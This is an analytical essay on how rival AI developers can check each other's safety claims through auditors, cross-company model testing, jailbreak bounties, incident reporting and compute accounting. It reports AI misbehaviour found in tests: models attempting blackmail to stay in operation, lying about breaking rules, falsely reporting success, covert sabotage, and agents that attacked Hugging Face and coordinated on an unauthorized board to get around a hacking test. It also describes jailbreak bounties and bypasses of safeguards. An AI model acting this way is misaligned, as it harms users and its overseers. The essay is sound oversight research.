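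The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI fall well short of the highest level, since the companies decide what the evaluators can see and for how long. These arrangements still help evaluators find honest mistakes, such as a miscounted survey answer or a gap in monitoring. Companies in a race probably make many such mistakes, and auditors can find them without suspecting anyone of lying.

More access will not help auditors if nobody knows what a good result looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of auditing was getting ahead of the science. Companies do not yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. They report models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can confirm the scores but must still rely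 on judgment to interpret them.

Cotra wanted the evidence itself to be public, because researchers cannot develop shared standards from judgments they cannot examine. But as Anthropic's redactions show, the evidence other researchers need to evaluate METR's reasoning may also contain methods that competitors could copy. One compromise would be to publish the evidence a few months later, once most of its commercial value has gone, though by then it would be less useful for deciding what to do.

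### Standards and legal duties

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in July 2026, and talks followed. A common standard could solve part of Cotra's problem by defining what developers must claim and what evidence counts, and it could stop a company from setting its own standard for passing. But a body created and funded by competing developers could set the standard at whatever level its least careful member would accept. Without penalties, it might achieve as little as Responsible Care did in the chemical industry.

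The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models for severe risks, in addition to doing their own testing.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including access to its chain of thought and to the version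 with the fewest safeguards.

These duties make it harder for a developer to avoid outsiders, but the developer still chooses who evaluates the model before release. The developer sends its detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. A competitor therefore has to rely on the AI Office to read the report critically. The code also doesn't bind every company, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The AI Act still applies to Meta's models in Europe, but a company can show compliance in ways other than following the code.

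### Relying on an auditor someone else chose

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

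These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its reports still have some value to a competitor. METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence in public, disclosed the canceled check and contradicted the impression left by a public risk report. An auditor that wanted only to please Anthropic would have done none of this. METR has not yet published a finding that delayed Anthropic by months, which would be a harder test.

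How independent an auditor must be depends on how suspicious the competitor already is. In the worked example based on Askell and colleagues' paper, a developer would be careful only if it was at least 75% confident that its rival would be careful too. Suppose an auditor examines the rival. It never accuses a careful company, but it catches a hasty one only with probability *q*. If the developer's confidence was *p* before the audit, a clean report raises it to

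*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

The results below use invented numbers:

| Confidence before the audit | Confidence after a clean report if *q* is 50% | Smallest *q* that raises confidence to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 82% | 22% |
| **50%** | 67% | 67% |
| **30%** | 46% | 86% |

Suppose the developer also sees a 40% chance that its rival's chosen auditor is too friendly to report anything bad. The auditor's chance of catching haste then falls from 50% to 30%. After a clean report, a developer that started at 70% would still reach 77%, which is just enough, but one that started at 50% would reach only 59%. So a developer that is nearly convinced can use a rather weak auditor, while a developer that deeply distrusts its rival needs an excellent auditor and will probably distrust one that the rival chose.

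Auditors also have to look for haste. In this calculation, a report on how quickly a company is advancing has a *q* of about zero, however honest the auditor. So does a report on a finished model if the competitor wants to know whether the company will wait before releasing the next one. If a company can cancel a check that is going badly, the results of the checks it allows to finish will look better than they should. An auditor's right to disclose limits and refusals is therefore especially valuable. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have some version of this right, so a competitor can at least take into account when they report none.

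Competitors could also choose an auditor together. METR has worked with five large developers, and in early 2026 it assessed four of them over the same month. If two rivals gave the same team the same access, the team could tell each whether the other was keeping to a rule, without revealing how either trains its models. Both would have to trust the team not to carry secrets between them, and would probably want rules about its members taking jobs at either company. Each could also make its access agreement depend on the other's, so that neither could end the audit without alerting the other.

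## Rival companies testing each other's models

Two competitors can test each other's models directly instead of relying on an auditor. Each company has staff who have spent years finding similar faults in its own models, and it may trust those staff more than an auditor its rival chose. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025.

### What the 2020 report asked for

Red teaming, or looking for flaws by thinking like an attacker, was routine in computer security by 2020. A growing number of AI companies had red teams, but few had staff who knew how to attack AI models.

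Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers run red teaming exercises and share their methods. They also suggested forming a community of red teaming professionals from many organizations. Its members would see many different systems, so they could spot attacks that work against several systems and warn companies outside the group. Companies that could not afford a good red team could share the cost of one.

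Brundage and colleagues left open what such a group should work on and how it would handle proprietary information. These questions are connected because companies in a very competitive field, such as self-driving cars, could learn a lot from each other but also have valuable secrets to protect. The researchers proposed that companies could instead share only what isn't proprietary.

### The exercise of 2025

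In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which ran ChatGPT at the time. The two Claude models, o3 and o4-mini can reason at length before answering. All six models were already available to the public, and the testers reached them through an API, the connection customers' software uses.

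Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards, such as filters, so they wouldn't interrupt the tests. The results therefore describe the models without their full protection. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, Anthropic wanted to find the most worrying things the models might try if given the chance. The figures don't show how often the models behave this way in ordinary use.

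OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

| Area | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflicting instructions** | Whether a model keeps to its operator's rules when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at protecting a password, and slightly beat o3 when instructions conflicted |
| **Jailbreaking** | Whether users can talk a model into giving forbidden help | The Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini |
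| **Hallucination** | Whether a model invents facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| **Scheming** | Whether a model breaks rules and lies about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |

In the main jailbreaking test, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, with about 20 versions of each question, and an automatic grader scored the answers. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and found that the grader had often marked tactful refusals as failures, more often for Claude. They concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on this test. A company that wanted to embarrass its rival could have published only the raw scores.

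The hallucination tests showed a difference in policy on when to refuse. When asked about real people and given no web access, the Claude models refused almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. On a second set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

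OpenAI designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research. Each model went through 13 scenarios, 100 times each. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then gets a task where the tool would produce a much better result. In another, it gets an impossible programming job, and the testers check whether it falsely reports success. OpenAI found almost no difference on average between the two companies' models. But o3 usually stated plainly in its reasoning that it was going to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it deceived people, which would make Opus 4 harder to monitor.

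*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarizes Anthropic's half of the work. AI agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, of about 100 turns each. Anthropic's researchers also built fictional situations by hand in which a model could choose to blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

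Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than its own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse and were much more willing to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion. All the models sometimes told users what they wanted to hear. In the worst cases they endorsed a user's delusions, which Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did most often. All of them would also attempt blackmail to stay in operation if they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

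o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The Claude models succeeded more often at secret sabotage, mainly because they were better at working alone. Anthropic was not acutely concerned that any of the models would carry out high-stakes sabotage or escape control. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in every model except o3.

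Both sets of tests may have favored one company's models. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by trying to make its own smaller models fail, which could make OpenAI's models look worse. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results, and most of its tests used a text format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Both companies disclosed these problems, and OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions.

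### What the companies learned

OpenAI said that Anthropic's results broadly agreed with its own and confirmed its research priorities. It valued Anthropic's more unusual tests, such as those on whistleblowing and spiritual conversations, because they covered situations that its own tests did not emphasize. It also said that the tests were straightforward to run and that shared software would make them even easier.

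OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, which it released in early August, was less prone to flattery, invented facts and misuse. It did not credit this to Anthropic's tests, which had ended only weeks earlier. Neither company has said that the results led it to delay a model.

Anthropic concluded that methods for testing alignment still needed a lot of work, and it wanted to publish its materials so that others could test models without a special partnership. It later released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. A second version, in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for models to recognize.

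### What a rival can conclude

By the end of the exercise, Anthropic had learned a good deal about how o3 behaved under pressure. But it had not seen how OpenAI trained o3 or what OpenAI's managers did with warnings from their own staff. It also had no results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released before either company published its findings. Testing a model already on sale is too late to affect the decision to release it, and the results reveal little about whether the company would hold back its next model.

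Such tests can show that a developer was careless more reliably than they can show that it was careful. A model may do well because its developer took its time, was skilled or got lucky. But if a rival finds serious faults within a few weeks, the developer either missed them or released the model anyway. Anthropic's results on biological weapons are evidence of this kind against OpenAI, though not very strong evidence, because the filters OpenAI had relaxed might have kept some of the answers from reaching real customers.

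Models that recognize tests are a problem here too. UK AISI built a tool to imitate real use and found no instances of three Anthropic models sabotaging research, but the models could still recognize the safety-related scenarios to some extent.

### Why a second round fell through

In 2026 the two companies came close to testing each other's models again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) summarized the proposed terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

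OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's models reached the contract stage, but the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). The workload was probably not the reason, since OpenAI had found the first round straightforward. Ehsan suggested that a company that reveals its model's weaknesses bears the commercial cost immediately, while the safety benefits are spread widely.

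One commercial danger is distillation, or training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. According to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, the copy can reach perhaps 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power. A tester has to collect a model's answers, as would a company that wanted to copy it. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, the same month the two companies published their joint results. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

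Testing by rivals also creates a legal risk. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. That liability could make warnings effective by penalizing hasty releases, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep rivals from testing its models.

Musk nonetheless supports the idea. In July 2026 he urged leading companies to hold a safety call every few weeks and to review one another's models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He gave more detail in a September interview, which Li (李) recounted in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Companies would give competitors API access to a new model before releasing it, and the competitors would run their own tests and raise the alarm if they found a problem. Musk compared this to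 having someone else proofread a book, since writers stop seeing their own mistakes. He thought records of the testers' activity would expose any attempt at distillation.

If a competitor tested a model before release, any warning would arrive while the developer could still delay the release, which the 2025 tests could not do. But the competitor would also see how good the new model was, and might cut short testing of its own models to keep up. The deal that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed would have avoided this problem by excluding unreleased models, though any warning would then have come after release.

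Rival AI companies have gone ahead with other kinds of cooperation. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026), and the three companies were planning their own standards body. Six companies, including these three, have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December. The commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) do not include testing one another's models.

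A company can also test its rivals' models without a joint exercise. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to see whether they would act against people's wishes when given a lot of autonomy. This covered more companies than the 2025 exercise. But a company that tests alone cannot count on its rivals to relax their safeguards for it, and it doesn't get the benefit of having them test its models in return.

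### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

Competitors can also tell each other about dangers they have found themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing. In March 2025, all of its members signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its later *Progress Update* describe three categories:

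- Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit, such as ways around a model's safeguards or tampering with its training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into models or manipulate them, including information about who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

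The Forum reports that its members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were also sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies.

Most of this information helps members protect themselves against outsiders, so they have little reason to hold it back. Sharing it is useful, but a company that passes on a newly discovered jailbreak may still be rushing its next release. Competitors would learn more from reports on dangerous capabilities. If a company discloses that a model in training has become much better at hacking, its rivals learn about a danger they may soon face, but also how far ahead the company is.

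Because sharing is voluntary, a member that reports nothing may have found nothing or may have chosen not to share. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer rules and protections to encourage companies to share.

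### Harsh testers and gentle testers

A company that tests a competitor's model has a reason to be harsh, since bad results may win it customers. If the competitor is testing its models at the same time, it also has a reason to be gentle, because the competitor could respond to a damaging report with one of its own. Ehsan warned that two dominant companies that certify each other might keep smaller ones out of the market without making AI much safer.

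How much a report should change anyone's mind depends on which kind of tester wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A harsh tester gives a bad report to 90% of unsafe models and 50% of safe ones. A gentle tester gives a bad report to 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. The chance that the model is safe then becomes:

| | After a good report | After a bad report |
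|---|---|---|
| **Harsh tester** | 83% | 36% |
| **Gentle tester** | 61% | 11% |

A test result is more convincing when it goes against the tester's bias. In 2025, Anthropic had a commercial reason to rank its own best model above OpenAI's, so its finding that o3 behaved better than Opus 4 is fairly convincing. The same motive could have influenced its criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI did not dispute that criticism. Neither company seems to have gone easy on the other to protect itself, though one exercise is limited evidence. Companies may become more cautious once lawyers expect the results to be used in court.

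Rivals are most useful to each other when their tests differ. If two companies' tests each miss one serious flaw in five, independently of each other, both will miss only one in 25. If both companies use the same tests, they will still miss one in five. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that collaboration could make red teams too similar and give companies false confidence. Common software makes testing cheaper and results easier to compare, but it also makes this problem more likely. Musk wanted companies to publish their testing tools but worried that developers would train models to pass particular tests. A company could partly avoid this by publishing most of its tests and keeping a few to use on its rivals' models.

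### Whether to publish

Two rivals that test each other's models could reassure each other without publishing the results, because each knows what its own tests found. Publication matters more to their other competitors, who would otherwise learn nothing. It also discourages testers from exaggerating or hiding faults, because other people can repeat many of the tests on a model that is on sale.

But fear of bad publicity may stop a company from taking part. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought considerable control over what outside evaluators can publish, partly to protect trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The commenter on the Forum thought companies' lawyers and press officers might be more willing to approve sharing safety research with other developers than with the public.

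Computer-security researchers often handle a similar conflict by giving a company a fixed time to repair a flaw before they announce it. AI companies could do the same with pre-release tests. The tester would send its warning privately, then publish it a few months later with the date it was sent. Other competitors could compare that date with the release date to see whether the developer had waited.

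## Bounties and incident reports

Developers invite only a few specialists, such as auditors and testers from rival companies, to examine their systems. A bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding and reporting flaws, lets a developer invite many more people. In an incident report, the developer itself tells others that something has gone wrong. In both cases, as with the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing, a competitor has to decide what it means when nothing is reported.

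### The proposal and Twitter's trial

Software companies have long paid people who find security flaws in their products. These bounties give finders a legal alternative to selling a flaw or making it public, and by 2020 companies had paid out many millions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues proposed similar bounties for bias and safety problems in AI systems. Outsiders who noticed such problems had little reason to report them and no formal way to do so, and many cases came to light only through journalists and campaign groups.

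A company that offers a bounty has to decide how much to pay for flaws of different severity, who will judge the entries, and when to tell the public. It also has to fix the flaws people find, which isn't always possible with an AI model. Brundage and colleagues thought a company might pay even for a flaw it couldn't fix, because it could then warn its users. They worried that a badly specified bounty would draw skilled people into useless work, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance.

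Twitter tried a bias bounty in the summer of 2021. Users had noticed that its photo-cropping program seemed to crop out Black faces more often than white ones, and the company's researchers had confirmed this. Twitter then shared the code and offered prizes for finding other harms, hoping to set a precedent for the industry.

The contest lasted about a week and drew roughly 32 entries, most of them in the last few hours, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for showing that the program favored young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs and favored English text over Arabic. The prizes totaled $7,000 (Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021)).

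Judging the entries was harder than paying for them because people disagree about what counts as harm, whereas it is usually clear whether a hacker got into a system. Twitter gave extra points for problems that affect more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this would discourage entrants from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people, who sometimes suffer the worst of it.

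Twitter's bounty risked few trade secrets, since the algorithm's code was already public and the company had partly retired it. Twitter still got headlines calling the algorithm racist, ageist and ableist, while a competitor with an equally biased algorithm and no bounty got none.

### Anthropic's bounties of 2025

Anthropic used bounties to test filters meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Entrants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype over two months, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

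Anthropic then built a cheaper version, which added about 24% to computing costs and hardly increased refusals. In February 2025 it let the public attack this version for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 for those four entries.

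Anthropic may have made the filters cheaper by making them weaker, but these results don't establish that. The two rounds used different questions, and the prototype's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What an unclaimed prize proves

Suppose a system has one serious flaw, and each of *n* people searching independently has a probability *q* of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is

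(1 − *q*)^*n*

With 100 searchers and a *q* of 1%, this is about 37%, so the flaw would survive more than one such bounty in three. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance that each searcher finds the flaw | All 10 searchers miss it | All 100 miss it | All 1,000 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 35% | Below 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| **1%** | 90% | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 90% | 37% |

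Anthropic's second round gives a very rough estimate of *q*. One of the 339 entrants, or about 0.3%, found a universal jailbreak. If the prototype had a flaw that was equally hard to find, there was about a 58% chance that all 183 people who attacked it would miss it. Counting hours instead of people gives about 44%. A competitor that initially put the chance of such a flaw at 50% should therefore have lowered its estimate only to between 31% and 37%. These figures are based on a single winner, so the true ones could be quite different.

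A competitor usually knows neither number. A company may publish how many people took part, but some of them may have given up after ten minutes. Searchers also aren't independent, because many try the same well-known tricks. If 100 people have only ten distinct sets of ideas between them, *n* is closer to 10, and a flaw with a *q* of 1% has a 90% chance of being missed.

The other number, *q*, is even harder to learn, since it depends on the searchers' skill, the time they spend, the size of the reward and what the rules allow. Software engineers can estimate it by planting a known flaw and counting how many testers find it. An AI company could do the same in a bounty and publish the count. This would show how good the searchers were at finding flaws like the planted one, although the flaws that matter most may be much harder to find.

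### An unclaimed prize in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use for hacking. Before the release, Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan ran a public bounty on very similar safeguards attached to another model, and a private one on Fable. By June 5 the public bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts had succeeded at any task, both at simpler ones. The private bounty had received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

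Anthropic acknowledged that these results were limited because entrants could not automate their attacks the way a determined criminal would, or go back a step after the safeguards blocked them. Both rules lower *q*. Testers at UK AISI, working under different conditions, got answers to some forbidden questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they still could not reliably get the model to complete a long hacking task.

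Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI models, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass minor because weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said simply that someone had bypassed the restriction within days. 0DIN, which runs its own AI bounties and so has an interest in the matter, counted 11 older methods that already worked.

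The bounty result and the bypass are compatible. Anthropic had reported that nobody found a *universal* jailbreak, and Amazon's method was narrow. But a competitor or government that had heard only that the safeguards withstood 100,000 attempts could easily have expected them to stop narrow jailbreaks too.

The episode is also a rare case in which one developer's finding about another's model took that model off the market, though Anthropic acted under a government order, not by choice. Its new filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The suspension may make companies less willing to invite outsiders to look for flaws, unless they can agree with governments beforehand on which flaws are serious.

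### Payment by severity

Anthropic has been drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort those attacks need and how easily other people could discover the method. Anthropic proposed the scale mainly to help companies and governments decide how urgently to respond, but it could also help set bounties.

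If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing that existing tools don't, it gets a 0 whatever its other scores. This rule is sensible but awkward in a race, because existing tools include competitors' models. When one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of a more careful company's model scores lower on the scale than it did before.

OpenAI has run bounties for universal jailbreaks that would get its models to give dangerous biological help. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden questions with one method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI made the program permanent and private and doubled the reward to $50,000. Entrants have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. The announcement didn't give the number of entrants, hours or winners for the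 earlier rounds, so a competitor could not begin the calculation above. It is reasonable to keep the jailbreaks secret, but OpenAI could publish those numbers without helping anyone misuse its models.

OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws now pays up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The gap may exist because a security flaw directly threatens the company and its customers, while most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people. But security researchers can also sell what they find elsewhere, so a company may have to pay more to compete with those buyers.

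### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Bounties reward people for finding flaws that might cause trouble, while incident reports cover cases where an AI system has already misbehaved. As with test results, revealing a problem hurts the company that reveals it, and most of the benefit goes to others.

In an invented example, six companies each have one incident to report. A company that reports loses 3, and each of the other five gains 1. If all six report, each gains 5 from the others' reports and loses 3 from its own, for a net gain of 2. But whatever the others do, each company does better by 3 if it stays silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reducing the loss from reporting doesn't end it until the loss falls to zero.

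Brundage and colleagues proposed a way for companies to report incidents with less risk to their reputations. A trusted neutral party would collect private information from companies under confidentiality agreements and remove anything that identified them. That party or another organization would run a secure database, which researchers would search for patterns. Companies would also publicly commit to reporting incidents routinely, so that a single report would attract less attention.

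Anonymous reporting has two weaknesses among frontier developers. There are so few developers that the details of a large incident could identify the company. Anonymity also hides who contributes, so companies can't reward a competitor that reports or stop sharing with one that doesn't. The neutral party could partly solve this by publishing how many incidents each company reports while keeping the incidents anonymous, though a high count might reflect either carelessness or unusual honesty.

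The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, had already begun the AI Incident Database when the 2020 report appeared. Volunteers and contractors built the pilot from public information. The database opened to the public later that year, and anyone can submit an incident, usually with a news article as evidence. It helps people learn how AI systems fail in use. But it lacks the private reports included in the 2020 design, and competitors can rarely use it to learn about recent failures inside a laboratory.

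### Reporting by law

A legal duty to report changes the incentives more directly, because it penalizes developers for staying silent. A 2025 California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

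The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Developers that follow the code of practice promise a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Both systems leave out much that a competitor would want to know. California's categories mostly involve death, injury or catastrophe. One covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A company could argue that a near miss doesn't qualify. Officials receive the reports in confidence, and the law provides for yearly public summaries, without company names, starting in 2027. The duty to report may therefore reassure a rival, but the rival can't check whether a particular company has complied.

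### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and by the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had breached a system during safety testing (International Business Times, *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns*, 2026). The timing fits the idea that companies find it easier to admit a failure after a rival does, though two disclosures are far too few to show this.

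OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their inquiry covered a single incident and was separate from METR's longer work inside AI companies. They published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its report.

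Earlier accounts of the incident described one or two agents, but the investigators found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, trying to get around a test of hacking ability. A competitor that relied on the earlier accounts would have known about the incident but badly misjudged its scale.

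METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report noted otherwise. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) acknowledged that the investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. An accurate account of that week can't establish whether similar things happened in other weeks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

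### Why completeness is hard to prove

An investigator can check every entry in a company's list of incidents and still not know what is missing, as with a list of its training runs. The company may have hidden some incidents, classified them as something else or never noticed them. Brundage and colleagues recognized in 2020 that regular reporting shows a company finds and admits some incidents, but that proving it reports them all would take other mechanisms.

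A second, independent search is one way to check whether a company's incident log is complete. Suppose the company has logged 40 incidents. An investigator who hasn't seen the log examines a random sample of the company's records and finds 20 incidents, 15 of which are in the log. The log seems to contain about three-quarters of all incidents, so the true total is probably around 53, and about 13 are missing from the log. The estimate will be too low if some kinds of incident are hard for both the company and the investigator to notice, and neither can find an incident that left no record.

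This kind of check requires the investigator, not the company, to choose where to look. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data to see how often similar behavior had occurred. Searching the training data would come closest to an independent count, because it could reveal incidents the company had never listed.

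## Measuring and attesting the use of computing power

A company's list of training runs is easier to check than its list of incidents. Nobody knows how many incidents there really were, but every training run needs chips, and inspectors can count those. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has and how fast they are can work out the most it could have trained, and can ask about any computing power that the listed runs don't explain.

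Chips are also fairly easy to track from factory to buyer. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make efficient chips for training AI.

### Accounting for computing power

By 2020 some researchers were publishing how much computing power they had used, mainly so that others could compare or repeat their results, but they had no standard way to measure it. Brundage and colleagues explained why a standard was hard to agree on. Training mixes calculations of different precision, and an 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, so a simple count of operations can be misleading. A project may also use several kinds of chip, or start from an existing model that took a lot of computing power to train.

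They therefore recommended a trial with a single project. They did not want to require detailed accounts from everyone, because these cost money and they weren't sure a common standard would work. But they saw that such accounts could help an auditor notice when a company had far more computing power than its audited project used, and ask what the rest was used for.

A simple account, with invented figures, shows how this works. A company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. In that time the chips can do

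100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic calculations of AI training. If the company declares one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.1 × 10^26 is left to explain. That is as much as all the chips can do in 32 days. The company may have spent it on answering customers' questions or on failed experiments, or it may have trained a second model.

The remainder depends heavily on the assumed utilization, the share of their top speed that the chips achieve:

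| Utilization | Total over 90 days | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| **26%** | 2.0 × 10^26 | Almost nothing |
| **35%** | 2.7 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| **40%** | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| **45%** | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

A company with something to hide could claim that its chips had run inefficiently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating a workload's best possible utilization among the problems researchers still have to solve.

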